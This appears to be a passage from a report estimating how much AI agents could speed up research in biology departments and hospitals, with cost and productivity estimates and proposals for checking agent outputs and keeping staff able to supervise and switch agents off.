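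OpenAI's overall progress looks less dramatic. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the measures differ, but it is another reason not to treat a doubling as the normal result of heavy AI use.

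### What a biology department or hospital could copy

The main differences concern checking, digital work, money, access and authority.

| Condition | Mathematics | AI company | Biology department | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | A computer can check formal proofs | Tests catch some errors, people the rest | Often needs a new experiment | Needs expert review, sometimes a clinical trial |
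| Digital work | Nearly all | Nearly all | Analysis and writing | Records and analysis, but little physical care |
| Money | Small for one person, large for a team of agents | Very large | Mostly grants for fixed purposes | Competes with patient care |
| Access | Public models | Unreleased models | Limits on some biology research | Only systems suitable for patient data |
| Authority | Mostly the mathematician | The company | The laboratory head, within ethics and safety rules | Shared among managers, clinicians and regulators |

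Money is a bigger obstacle than a $200 subscription suggests. At OpenAI's median rate of use, the $50,000 in credits Anthropic offers a research project would last one researcher about 21 days. Most biologists don't need that much AI, and the estimate uses list prices, but a department can't expect the same results from a small fraction of the computing.

In a biology department, Anthropic's experience applies best to desk work. Suppose desk work takes up 60% of research time and physical work the rest, and AI makes the desk work 1.8 times as fast, as METR's figures imply for Anthropic. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.6/1.8), or 1.36. If the department also has to spend a tenth of the original time on extra checking, the factor falls to 1.2. This estimate is probably optimistic, because biologists can't test an analysis as easily as an AI company can test code.

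Laboratories can reduce the work of checking an agent's results. Before trusting an agent with a year of gene-expression data, a laboratory could give it artificial data with a few known effects hidden in it, and see whether it finds them and reports no others. The laboratory would need to prepare this test only once and could reuse it for every new model. The test would catch an agent that used the wrong method, but it wouldn't establish that a discovery in the real data is true. The laboratory head could usually approve the test without asking a committee.

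A hospital has much less freedom. Its biggest concern is a missed mistake, which could injure a patient if it were in a dosing table. The formula c < pT leaves this out because it assumes that the person checking catches every mistake. A hospital should therefore count the expected harm from missed errors along with the checking time, and may be right to refuse an agent that would save a researcher hours.

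In OpenAI's table of success rates, agents do best at watching a process and reporting problems, so a hospital might start with that kind of work. A clinical trial has plenty of it, such as finding missing entries or impossible dates in the trial's database. A person can check each one against the original record in a minute or two. The agent needs permission to read the database but not to change it, so its mistakes would waste staff time without altering anybody's treatment. The hospital could first run it on a finished trial, where the staff already know most of the errors.

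Even AI companies have to slow down when oversight doesn't keep up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training work while it strengthened security and monitoring. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI was 77% higher in September than in January. A hospital that gives agents more work should expect to need more people to supervise them, and should give those people the authority to switch the agents off.
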